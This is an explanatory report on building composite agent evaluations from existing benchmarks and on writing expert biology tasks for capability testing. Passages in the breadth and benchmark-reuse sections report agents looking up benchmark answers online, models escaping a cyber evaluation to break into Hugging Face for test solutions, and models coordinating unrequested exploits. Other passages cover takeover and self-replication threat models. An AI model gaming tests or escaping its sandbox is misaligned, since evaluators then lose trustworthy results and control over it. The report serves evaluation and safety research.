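# Building Agent Evaluations from Existing Benchmarks: Breadth, Relevance and Expert Tasks

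## What a composite agent evaluation is

A composite agent evaluation combines existing benchmarks into one test of AI agents. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts. An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, together with software that lets it act over many steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser.

Evaluators usually combine existing benchmarks because they want to cover many fields and cannot write good tasks in all of them. Some want to know which agent works best. Others are looking for high-stakes abilities, which are those that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as attacking computer networks, helping to make biological weapons or automating AI research. A collection that serves the first group well may serve the second badly, and this causes much of the difficulty in building these evaluations.

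### One bug, start to finish

Composite agent evaluations often include *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023), a benchmark of 2,294 real software problems. The problems come from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers publish code and discuss its faults. In one problem, a user had reported that Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formats the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting is on. The model receives this report and a snapshot of the project's code, and has to produce a patch, a list of lines to add and remove.

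That package is a task, consisting of an instruction, a starting state and a criterion of success. The environment is whatever the agent can inspect and change. Here it includes the code and, in most newer set-ups, an isolated computer to run it on. The verifier decides whether the attempt succeeded, and may consist of tests, fixed rules or a second model acting as judge. SWE-bench uses tests that the model does not see. At least one test per task failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. A median of 51 other tests per task check that the rest of the program still works. A patch counts as a success only if it passes all the tests.

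SWE-Llama, a model that Jimenez and colleagues trained for the benchmark, failed on the Sphinx problem. It edited the right function but wrote the code as though the setting were always on. A person skimming the patch might well have accepted it, but one of the tests caught the mistake by building the documentation with the setting off and comparing the output.

The remaining piece is the harness (many papers write "scaffold"), the software around the model that gives it tools, manages the text it sees and carries out its actions. The models of 2023 had almost no harness. The researchers pasted some files into the prompt and the model answered once, which is why *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls such systems "semi-agents". Later harnesses added a terminal through which the model could search and edit files. Even the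 small amount of software in the original experiments mattered. Claude 2, the best model in the main comparison, solved 1.96% of the problems when a keyword search chose which files to show it, and 4.8% when it received exactly the files that the real fix had changed. The model and the bugs were the same in both runs, although no engineer would be told in advance which files to change.

A score measures a model and its harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes in its definitions. The guide calls a single attempt at a task a "trial" and recommends several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run. It also distinguishes what an agent reports from what it has done. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, a good verifier checks the airline's database for the reservation.

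### Four things that share the name

People use "composite" for at least four products, and the Sphinx bug would play a different part in each.

A battery runs whole benchmarks side by side and reports a score for each one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2026) covers nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service, including a reduced version of SWE-bench. The Sphinx bug could affect only the SWE-bench score. A reader can see, for example, that an agent writes good code but handles airline customers poorly, and can ignore the benchmarks that do not matter to them.

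In a curated set, the makers pick individual tasks from many benchmarks and discard the rest. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin et al., 2026) describes Harbor-Index, which has 82 tasks from 29 benchmarks. A task like the Sphinx bug would count for a little over one percentage point of the total, the same as a task from any other field. The test is short and cheap to run, but it has fewer than three tasks per benchmark on average, so its results provide little information about any one field.

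An index is a number calculated from benchmark scores, many of which other people produced. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and gives values for 264 models. Some of the scores come from Epoch's own runs, some from public leaderboards and some from the companies that made the models. The index doesn't show whether a model fixed the Sphinx bug, because it uses only one overall percentage for SWE-bench, but it can compare models that were never run on the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, describes this as "stitching" benchmarks together through the models they have in common. Some indexes are similar to batteries. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, states in its *Capability Indexes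 Methodology* that it runs every component itself, as in a battery, and then combines the scores with a formula.

The last product scores one agent by how much it improves another. In Auto-Enhance, which has this design, the agent under evaluation modifies a second agent, and existing benchmarks such as SWE-bench measure the second agent before and after the changes. The second agent attempts the Sphinx bug as part of that measurement, so the agent under evaluation never has to.

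A criticism of one product often doesn't apply to the others. For example, missing scores matter for an index but hardly at all for a battery, and tiny samples matter most for a curated set.

### From language tests to agent batteries

Combining existing benchmarks into one evaluation is a practice older than agents. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing datasets on understanding English sentences and ranked systems by their average score. An earlier collection, SentEval, had also reused existing datasets. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, testing 27 models in eight environments. Five were new and three were adapted from earlier benchmarks: ALFWorld (household chores in a text game), WebShop (online shopping) and Mind2Web (tasks on real websites). In the same year, Jimenez and colleagues criticized this style of testing as a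 "potpourri". They argued that each task in such a mixture tends to be too easy and to exercise only one or two narrow skills, so the total score gives little insight into what a model can do or how to improve it. They proposed SWE-bench as a deeper alternative, and it has since become a standard part of these mixtures. Shi and colleagues count more than 200 agent suites released since 2024, and by May 2026 they had converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format. *UniACE* (2026) and *AgentCompass* (2026) are other recent attempts to run many of these suites through one system.

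### Why evaluators reuse benchmarks

The most obvious reason to build from existing benchmarks is to save time. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passed. It also advises writing a reference solution for each task, to prove that the task is solvable and the verifier works. A company testing its own product can begin with 20 to 50 tasks of this quality, drawn from failures it has already seen. Someone testing agents across eight or ten fields has to meet the same standard in each, usually without known failures to draw on.

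Expertise is often the harder constraint. Machine-learning engineers can judge a bug fix but not a plan for a virology experiment, and they may not know enough virology to notice that a question they wrote has two defensible answers. Even software tasks need checking by professionals. When OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, it had professional developers vet the tasks, with three annotations for each, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes.

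The verifier can take more work to create than any other part of a task. Jimenez and colleagues had to do little of that work for SWE-bench, because the developers of the 12 projects had already written the tests. They started from about 90,000 proposed code changes and kept only merged ones that resolved a reported issue, changed the test files, installed without errors and made at least one failing test pass. Anyone who adopts SWE-bench gets tasks that have already been through this filtering.

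Evaluators also hope that reusing benchmarks will let them compare new results with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues preferred existing datasets because researchers had already implicitly agreed that these were challenging and interesting. For agents, comparability is probably the weakest of the usual reasons for reusing benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues looked at earlier work on their nine benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had tested four or more of their chosen models with the same harness. Adapting a benchmark can also make new scores incomparable with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues warn that scores on GLUE's converted version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a pronoun puzzle, do not correspond systematically to scores on the original. Liu and colleagues likewise had to alter Mind2Web so that models could attempt it without extra training.

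Reusing a benchmark also takes work. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that setting up a single agent benchmark could take a person-week before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard existed. That is still far less work than writing one.

### What comes along with a borrowed benchmark

A benchmark's design reflects its makers' purposes. Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench from popular projects because these tend to be better maintained and tested, and they wanted to help make language models more useful. Those choices were sensible for their purpose but have nothing to do with detecting danger. A composite that includes SWE-bench inherits its choice of projects, whether or not that choice suits the new question. This is a concern about construct validity, which is how far a score reflects the ability it is said to measure.

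Convenience also affects which benchmarks are selected. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed 30 benchmarks across five fields in which people build and deploy agents, but they postponed cybersecurity, one of the five, because it was difficult to integrate with their system. They disclose this gap, and it is tolerable in a leaderboard of everyday agents. But an evaluator who reused the same nine benchmarks to look for high-stakes abilities would miss cybersecurity, which is one of the main ones.

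Errors in the source benchmarks also carry over into a composite evaluation. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at 43% for its three lower tiers and 40% for the top one. Shi and colleagues had people review the hardest candidates for Harbor-Index, and the reviewers rejected roughly a third as broken. Faults probably collect among the hardest tasks because every agent fails when the verifier rejects correct answers, which makes the task look as if it is beyond current agents. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails every one of many trials on a task, the most likely explanation is a fault in the task. Selecting tasks for difficulty therefore also selects for defects, unless someone checks the tasks.

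Most benchmarks are public, so their answers can leak. A model may have been trained on them, or an agent may look them up during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, instead of solving the task. Wang and colleagues guarded against leaks by including four datasets with privately held test data. Jimenez and colleagues could not keep the answers to SWE-bench private because they were already on GitHub, so they compared results on problems from before and after the start of 2023. Most models did about equally well on both, which suggested that leaks had not helped them much. The comparison does not cover models whose developers gathered training data after SWE-bench came out.

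The range of difficulty is fixed as well, while agents keep improving. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Of the 54 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues ran, 13 were largely saturated, with the best models scoring above 90%. How much saturation matters depends on the product. Epoch AI deliberately added older benchmarks to its index because, according to its *FAQ*, a wider range of difficulty gives more precise estimates. In a battery meant to catch a new and dangerous ability, a saturated component costs money to run, raises the average and provides almost no information about the newest agents.

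### The order of the work

Someone building a composite goes through roughly these steps, though the audit often sends them back to an earlier one:

1. Choose the component benchmarks, weighing breadth against relevance to high-stakes abilities.
2. Write the biology tasks that no existing benchmark supplies, often with a safer proxy task standing in for an ability that nobody can test directly.
3. Do the same for cybersecurity.
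4. Get all the components running under one harness, and check that the adapted versions still give the scores the originals gave.
5. Find the broken, leaked and saturated tasks, then repair or drop them.
6. Combine the component scores, if a single number is worth having.
7. If the question is whether one agent can improve another, set up the components as a before-and-after measure.
8. Work out which claims about an agent's abilities the results can support.

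## Choosing components: breadth against relevance to high-stakes abilities

Before looking at any benchmarks, an evaluator should write down the claim that the score must support, because different claims need different components. The claim might be that model A is generally more capable than model B, that a model is below some danger threshold, or that an ability is rising at a certain rate.

A general comparison of two models needs tasks that span many fields and that at least one of the models sometimes fails. Both models need to run in the same harness. It hardly matters whether a given task relates to dangerous abilities.

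A claim about a danger threshold rests on a few components, and the evidence needed depends on whether the claim is that an agent has an ability or lacks it. Failure on an easy task can be enough to rule an ability out, provided that the agent had a decent harness and really tried. For example, an agent that can't install a program won't carry out a cyberattack by itself. Showing that an agent has the ability requires tasks about as hard as the real thing. Many existing benchmarks are useful only for ruling abilities out, and they lose that use once models start to pass them.

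To measure a rate of change, the evaluator has to run the same tasks under the same conditions at each date. The tasks must vary enough in difficulty that old models solve some and new models still fail some. Replacing a saturated component is sensible for most purposes, but here it makes later scores impossible to compare with earlier ones unless the evaluator runs the old and new versions side by side for a while.

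### From a threat to a benchmark

The table below pairs claims and threats with benchmarks that might be relevant to them. Many of the pairings come from TakeOverBench, a website that Otto (2026) announced in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* for two campaign groups, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory. The limits given for cyberattacks draw on *Capability evaluations are not on track* (2025), a call for research proposals from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy.

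| Claim or threat | Ability | Candidate benchmark | What success would show | What it would not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model is generally more capable | Everyday computer work | The nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | The agent can handle coding, web, science and customer-service tasks | Much about attacks or weapons |
| Attacks on computer networks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | Cybench | The agent can solve security puzzles, the hardest of which take people days | That it can find unknown flaws in well-defended software |
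| Biological weapons | Laboratory knowledge and planning | LAB-Bench, Virology Capabilities Test | The model can answer expert questions and help to plan experiments | That anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory |
| Automated AI research | Machine-learning engineering | MLE-bench, RE-Bench | The agent can improve models on set problems | That it can choose good problems or run a research programme |
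| Loss of control | Copying itself and acquiring resources | RepliBench | The agent can do separate steps, such as obtaining computing power | That it can join the steps up while people try to stop it |
| Mass manipulation | Persuasion | MakeMeSay | The model can steer one conversation | That it can change many people's beliefs |
| An ability is rising at a certain rate | Long tasks | METR's time-horizon tasks | Agents are completing longer tasks than before | That the trend will last, or holds for other kinds of work |

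The fit between benchmark and threat varies a lot. TakeOverBench is based on nine dangerous abilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023. Its makers looked through dozens of public benchmarks and picked those that seemed most rigorous and relevant. The weakest match is probably the one for political strategy, ForecastBench, which tests predicting events, because someone who can predict an election may not know how to win one. Deception is on the 2023 list but had no benchmark on the site in spring 2026. At the time, the site had also gone 13 months without a new result for chemical weapons, persuasion or self-copying. The site shows these gaps, and its makers accept that some scores may not reflect the ability they are paired with.

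### Open Philanthropy's criteria

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for new agent benchmarks, and it later gave $25 million in grants. It wanted benchmarks that would lead sceptics and worriers to agree more about what agents could soon do, and it prioritised three properties.

Open Philanthropy began with construct validity, which an evaluator can check by asking whether a model could score well without having the ability being tested, or badly despite having it. It wanted tasks drawn from real professions, or from real crimes such as identity theft, with as few departures from the real setting as possible. It held games to a higher standard because nobody knows how skill at chess translates into effects on the world.

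It also argued that the hardest tasks in a benchmark should take an expert in a common, well-paid profession a few hours or more, and that success on them should clearly matter. Mustafa Suleyman's proposal to tell an AI system to make a million dollars was an extreme example. Most of the other tasks could be shorter and simpler.

The remaining criterion was a continuous scale, so that scores would rise gradually as agents improved. Evaluators could give partial credit, or break a long task such as a phishing attack into smaller ones (researching the target, writing the email, copying a login page). They could also pick tasks with no natural ceiling, such as improving another model's performance. Open Philanthropy said it didn't know how to guarantee gradual progress, since scores on several benchmarks had recently jumped from under 10% to over 50%.

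In exchange, it would accept benchmarks that were expensive to run, needed human graders, gave different results on different runs or had only ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. The qualities it would give up are roughly the ones that make a benchmark easy to reuse, so an evaluator who picks benchmarks because they are easy to install and grade automatically will tend to pass over those that do best on the three criteria.

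By 2025 Coefficient Giving wanted narrower tests. Government institutes had used two of the benchmarks it funded, LAB-Bench and Cybench, to test models before release, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten people in two of five LAB-Bench categories. The funder now asked for tests of abilities that a plausible route to global catastrophe would require, and the tests had to be hard enough to occupy world-class experts for days. It preferred a test of cyberattacks to a test of coding, and a test of the main bottlenecks in a cyberattack to either. High scores should require the agent to work out the subtasks and link them without help. A strong result should be compelling evidence that the model could cause serious harm, which the call described as ruling a risk in.

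One reader of Open Philanthropy's announcement, *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, objected that tests like Cybench and RE-Bench could not support any decision. The reply was that these tests are useful but imperfect proxies, already feed into governance proposals, and need to become harder before anyone relies on them. The objection seems right that the tests could not show a risk was present, but too strong in denying that they could help rule one out, at least while models were still failing them.

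### A suite built around one threat

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomy, published an example protocol in 2024 that is now mainly of historical interest. It illustrates how to build a suite by defining the threat before choosing the tests. The threat was an AI system that could carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without people being the bottleneck. The protocol did not cover models that might help a novice cause a pandemic, which METR said would need other tests.

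The protocol sorted tasks by how long they take a person. Level L held tasks of between 4^L and 4^(L+1) minutes, running from level 0 (one to four minutes) to level 6 (64 to 256 hours). The evaluator averaged repeated runs of each task, then averaged the tasks within each level, and added up the seven level averages. If that total is L, the score in hours is

H = 4^L / 60.

An agent with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50%, 10%, 0% and 0% gets a total of 3.34, which converts to about 1.7 hours. METR thought a model scoring below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after some further scaling. A model that crossed a threshold would not necessarily be dangerous, and the right response would often be to pause and build a better test.

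METR also gave the example of an agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks lasting several minutes and 20% of month-long ones, which earns it a respectable score of 2.8 hours. METR told evaluators to treat such a result as misleading, because an agent that fails so many short tasks shouldn't be finishing month-long ones.

### How an average dilutes one ability

A composite that covers many fields has a worse version of this problem. Suppose it has ten components with equal weights, one of them on cyberattacks. An old model scores 10% on that component and a new one scores 60%, and they tie on the other nine. The mean rises by 50/10 = 5 points. It would also have risen by 5 points if the new model had scored 5 points higher on every component, which would be a routine upgrade. A reader who sees only the mean can't tell which happened. If the new model had instead scored about 5.6 points lower on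 each of the other nine components, the mean would not have risen at all.

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate score for each ability, so that readers can see the cyber jump. However, each score then comes from fewer tasks. With 40 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 8 points, so some of the ten scores will change noticeably between models by chance, and people will be tempted to explain those changes.

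Another remedy is a threshold rule. For example, a cyber score above 40% could trigger a fuller assessment, whatever the other nine scores are. Someone has to justify that cutoff, and every extra threshold adds a chance of a false alarm. Ten independent thresholds, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

Some evaluators take the minimum score across components, which suits a claim that an agent is competent at everything. But a minimum understates most dangers, because an agent that scores 60% on cyberattacks and 5% on airline bookings would get 5% overall. It makes sense when a threat requires several abilities at once. In one TakeOverBench scenario, AI systems in powerful positions collude to take over, which requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy, so the weakest of these abilities limits the threat.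 But in the site's self-improvement scenario, skill at AI development is enough by itself.

Heavier weights help least. If the cyber component has half the total weight, the jump moves the mean by 25 points, which is easy to notice. But a 50-point rise on all nine other components also moves it by 25 points, so an evaluator can't tell from the mean which one happened. Biology and AI research also can't each have half the weight if cyber does. For an evaluator looking for dangerous abilities, it is probably best to report every component's score separately and set thresholds for the two or three abilities that would change a decision.

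### Arguments for relevance and for breadth

The case for relevance is that decisions depend on particular abilities. A developer might restrict access to a model because it can break into networks, but not because its average score rose by four points. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that an evaluation should measure how much closer a model brings a specified actor to a specified harm. Evaluators would have to say what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model removes and which barriers remain.

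By that standard, even tasks on the right subject can fall short. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol as people using only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found no significant effect on completing the work. Easy general tasks are even less useful for making decisions. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2023 that even if an agent did the tasks in web-browsing benchmarks perfectly, observers would still not know how close it was to doing anything more consequential.

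A broad collection of benchmarks is harder to overfit, because a developer can tune a model to one famous benchmark more easily than to thirty, and a leaked task moves a broad average less. But developers have much more commercial reason to train for coding and web tasks than for virology questions, so the general part of a composite may well be more overfitted than the part that tests high-stakes abilities.

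Breadth might also catch abilities that nobody thought to look for. METR acknowledged, for example, that its protocol would miss a model that was extraordinarily persuasive but poor with computers. This advantage is limited, though, because existing benchmarks cover only what their makers foresaw. CSIS describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get test solutions. Weeks earlier, models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits that nobody had asked for. Most batteries run each agent alone in its own environment, so none of their tasks would have allowed this kind of coordination.

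The remaining argument for breadth is generalisation. If dangerous abilities rise with general ability, a broad score is an easy substitute for tests of those abilities, which are hard to build.

### How far general capability tracks safety scores

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *Safetywashing*. They worried that many safety benchmarks might measure general capability, which would let developers present a more capable model as a safer one.

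The researchers took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put the benchmarks on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capabilities score. They calculated the Spearman correlation between that score and the models' results on each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, with 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, and the researchers treated anything below 0.4 as low.

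About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Sycophancy scores got worse as models became more capable, with a correlation of −0.67.

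The most useful results on high-stakes abilities concern WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. Ren and colleagues scored every benchmark with higher meaning safer, so a model did better on WMDP by getting more questions wrong. Scores correlated with general capability at −0.88 for biology, −0.81 for chemistry and −0.86 for cybersecurity, which means that more capable models strongly tended to have more hazardous knowledge. This supports using a broad capability score as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, but it is also a reason not to average safety scores with ability scores. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which evaluators may judge worse than GPT-2 because it is capable enough to help with weapon design.

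This evidence is limited. The models ranged from a tiny Qwen model to Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, and across such a range almost any two knowledge tests will rank models similarly. The correlation can't show whether the strongest model has crossed a danger threshold, and it comes from multiple-choice questions rather than agent tasks. Safeguards can also break the correlation. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks, and Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted. It would probably be hard to tell them apart by their average scores on ordinary tasks.

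A reader raised a similar objection under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the post that accompanied the paper. The reader suggested that the correlations might reflect history, because newer models have had both more capability training and more safety work. If developers began removing weapons knowledge from their best models, the WMDP correlation could change sign. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations depend on the chosen models and do not show a causal link, but defended them as a practical starting point. The post also distinguishes the benchmarks the study was about, which researchers try to improve on, from diagnostic ones, which check whether a model has reached some level of ability. A test for dangerous abilities is diagnostic, so a high correlation with capability is not a flaw.

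Later work gives reason to doubt labels as a guide to choosing components. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks for the same capability did, which suggests that a fifth reasoning benchmark adds little breadth to a composite. Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed. In one analysis, sharing a scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Components that all use a model as judge may therefore agree for a reason unrelated to the ability being tested. The study excluded multi-step tasks, so its findings may not carry over to agents.

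Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in quite different orders. Llama-3.1-8B ranked safest on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It ranked last on one R-Judge measure, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. This confusion may be common, since *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) classes 24 of 40 such benchmarks as safety-only.

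The same study gives a reason to be cautious about dropping a component because it seems to duplicate or oppose another. Wang, Han and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge with seven models, a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 with 18 models. Choosing a component also includes choosing its metric, because they found that R-Judge's headline metric gives 0.690 to a model that answers "unsafe" every time, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they evaluated.

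So a broad score gives some information about dangerous abilities, but the two are too loosely related for the score to show whether a particular model is below a threshold. A sensible composite would keep a small general part, to detect when a model is much more capable than earlier ones, and put most of the effort into testing the specific dangerous abilities.

### How developers use component results

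Anthropic uses component results in several ways in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. The strictest use is to rule out an ability. The *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 describes a set of biological risk evaluations that included LAB-Bench, virology tasks and trials with people. Anthropic could not rule out from the results that Opus 4 would give the level of help that calls for its ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with those protections, without requiring proof that the model was dangerous.

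Ruling out high-stakes abilities becomes harder as models pass the tests. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. If a new model is "significantly more capable", Anthropic has to discuss how it affects the previous risk report. Component scores can serve as an early warning that a model may meet this condition. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's more capable models. Comparing a new model with earlier ones saves a lot of testing, but any mistake in the earlier assessments carries over.

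In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic named the cyber components on which Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so readers don't have to rely on an average. Component results are only one input to other judgments in the card. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations rather than a change in any score.

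In biology, for example, automated benchmarks may contribute little to the hardest judgments. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not substitute for the rare expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that this conclusion depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from May 2026.

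Relying on judgement has critics. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with Anthropic's decision to release that model but thought the decision process was "breaking down" and might not get the next one right. Evaluators who use judgement can consider evidence that no component contains, such as the incidents of summer 2026, but outsiders can check a fixed threshold much more easily, even if the benchmark behind it is no longer very informative. Evaluators can make their judgement somewhat easier to check by writing down, before the run, which component results would change the decision and in which direction.

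## Writing expert tasks in biology

Few existing benchmarks test whether an agent could help someone make a biological weapon, so an evaluator who needs to know will probably have to commission some tasks. Writing these tasks is harder in biology than in software. Much laboratory skill is practical and unwritten. People learn to keep cells alive, for instance, by watching colleagues and seeing many healthy and dying cells. Experiments can also take weeks, so an evaluator can't check an answer by running it, the way SWE-bench runs tests on a patch. In August 2026, researchers used AI models to design viruses that kill bacteria, and only laboratory work could show which designs were right. CSIS reports that the researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, of which 16 worked.

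Specialists disagree about the right answer because it often depends on the cells, the enzyme or the habits of a particular laboratory. The most realistic tasks may also be hazardous, because anyone who writes a question about how to do something dangerous must also write the correct answer.

### One task, from idea to release

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can work out why a PCR experiment failed. PCR is a harmless, everyday method for making many copies of a stretch of DNA.

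The evaluator needs a biologist who has seen PCR fail many times. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) contracted people who held or were studying for doctorates in biology or related fields. Each extra requirement leaves fewer people to recruit, and *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) needed people to attempt tasks that mix biology with programming. It asked for a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology and at least two years of Python, and it checked CVs.

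The next step is to choose a skill that matters. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) first described the stages of a possible attack, from the initial idea through designing, building and testing a biological agent, and then wrote questions for those stages. PCR is far too common to matter in such a threat model, but diagnosing failed experiments matters because a novice without a supervisor is likely to get stuck at that point.

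Experts wrote troubleshooting tasks for LABBench2 by taking a real protocol, changing one detail so that the experiment would clearly fail, describing the failure and asking for the cause. In a PCR protocol, for example, an expert could cut the copying time to one minute for DNA that is 6,000 letters long, so that no full-length copies appear. The solver would have to find the length elsewhere in the protocol and notice that the time is too short.

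Experts can disagree about the correct answer to a question. A second biologist might object that some newer enzymes can copy 6,000 letters in a minute, so the question has to name the enzyme. Models also tend to suggest several changes at once, one of which may be right by luck, so Laurent and colleagues ask for a single important error. Some tasks have many correct answers, such as designing the short pieces of DNA that start a PCR. For these tasks, Laurent and colleagues wrote programs that simulate the reaction and check whether the design works. If no program can check the answer, experts have to decide in advance what a good answer contains and write a rubric.

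Other specialists then attempt the task without seeing the answer. Liu and colleagues paid $200 per finished task and allowed up to five hours. Their specialists spent 175 hours on three tasks, which works out at about $40 an hour and $7,000 in total. To make sure nobody used AI, the researchers took screenshots and compared submissions with models' answers. Short questions cost less to check. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialists had 15 to 30 minutes per question in the Virology Capabilities Test and similar sets, and could use anything except language models and colleagues. At $40 an hour, three specialists spending half an hour each would add $60 to the cost of the PCR question.

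Low scores from specialists are hard to interpret. Specialists averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three ABC-Bench tasks. They scored 21.1% on the 107 of the Virology Capabilities Test's 279 questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question in that test has between four and ten statements, and the solver has to pick out all the true ones. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time, independently, would get a six-statement question right only 0.8^6 = 26% of the time. A score of 21% is therefore compatible with knowing a lot of virology, but also with some of the official answers being wrong. The evaluator can check for wrong answers by showing specialists the official answer to questions they missed and asking whether they accept it.

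The evaluator also has to check whether the question and its answer are posted online, which would spoil the task. Looking up a fact, such as how fast a common PCR enzyme works, is fine if the agent would have web access in real use. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, some participants found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of academic questions, posted in full online. The researchers therefore stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

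The next step is the hazard review, which the PCR question would pass easily. For WMDP, at least two experts from different organisations had already checked the quality of each question. Li and colleagues then asked specialists to flag anything sensitive and immediately dropped every flagged question. Two further specialists judged each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers helped to check the whole set against US export controls. The researchers removed 122 biology questions as sensitive, about 7% of the biology total.

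Finally, someone has to decide who may see the task. Publishing it lets other people find mistakes and reuse it, but developers may train future models on it, deliberately or not. Li and colleagues published most of their questions and kept the 122 sensitive ones as a private test. The two models they ran on both sets got similar scores, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more hazardous knowledge. It seems sensible to store the questions and answers separately and give the answers to as few people as possible. Zhang and colleagues gave each benchmark a code name and withheld unpublished answers from the researchers collecting data.

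WMDP cost more than $200,000 for 4,157 questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, or about $50 per question. ABC-Bench cost more than $2,000 per task for the specialists' attempts, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. For comparison, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for work on capability evaluations in general.

### What the substitutes test

All of the benchmarks in this table stand in for laboratory work that nobody can safely or cheaply test on every new model.

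| Kind of task | Example | How people made it | What it tests | Result and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | WMDP | Specialists wrote questions from threat models | Knowledge close to hazardous topics | Yi-34B: 76.3% in biology (2024) |
| Troubleshooting questions | Virology Capabilities Test | Virologists wrote and reviewed questions | Practical advice on experiments | Leading model ahead of 94% of expert virologists (2025); experts: 21.1% without images (2026) |
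| Literature and protocol tasks | LABBench2 | Biologists wrote tasks from papers, databases and protocols | Finding and using information, spotting errors | Accuracy 26% to 46% lower than on LAB-Bench (spring 2026) |
| Agentic design | ABC-Bench | Researchers built tasks with tools and automatic checks | Designing DNA and programming a laboratory robot | Perfect scores by some models on two of three tasks (June 2026) |
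| Mixed expert tasks | COMPOSITE-STEM | Researchers wrote tasks and revised them after watching models try | Scientific reasoning with a terminal | Claude Opus 4.6: 21.4% (April 2026) |

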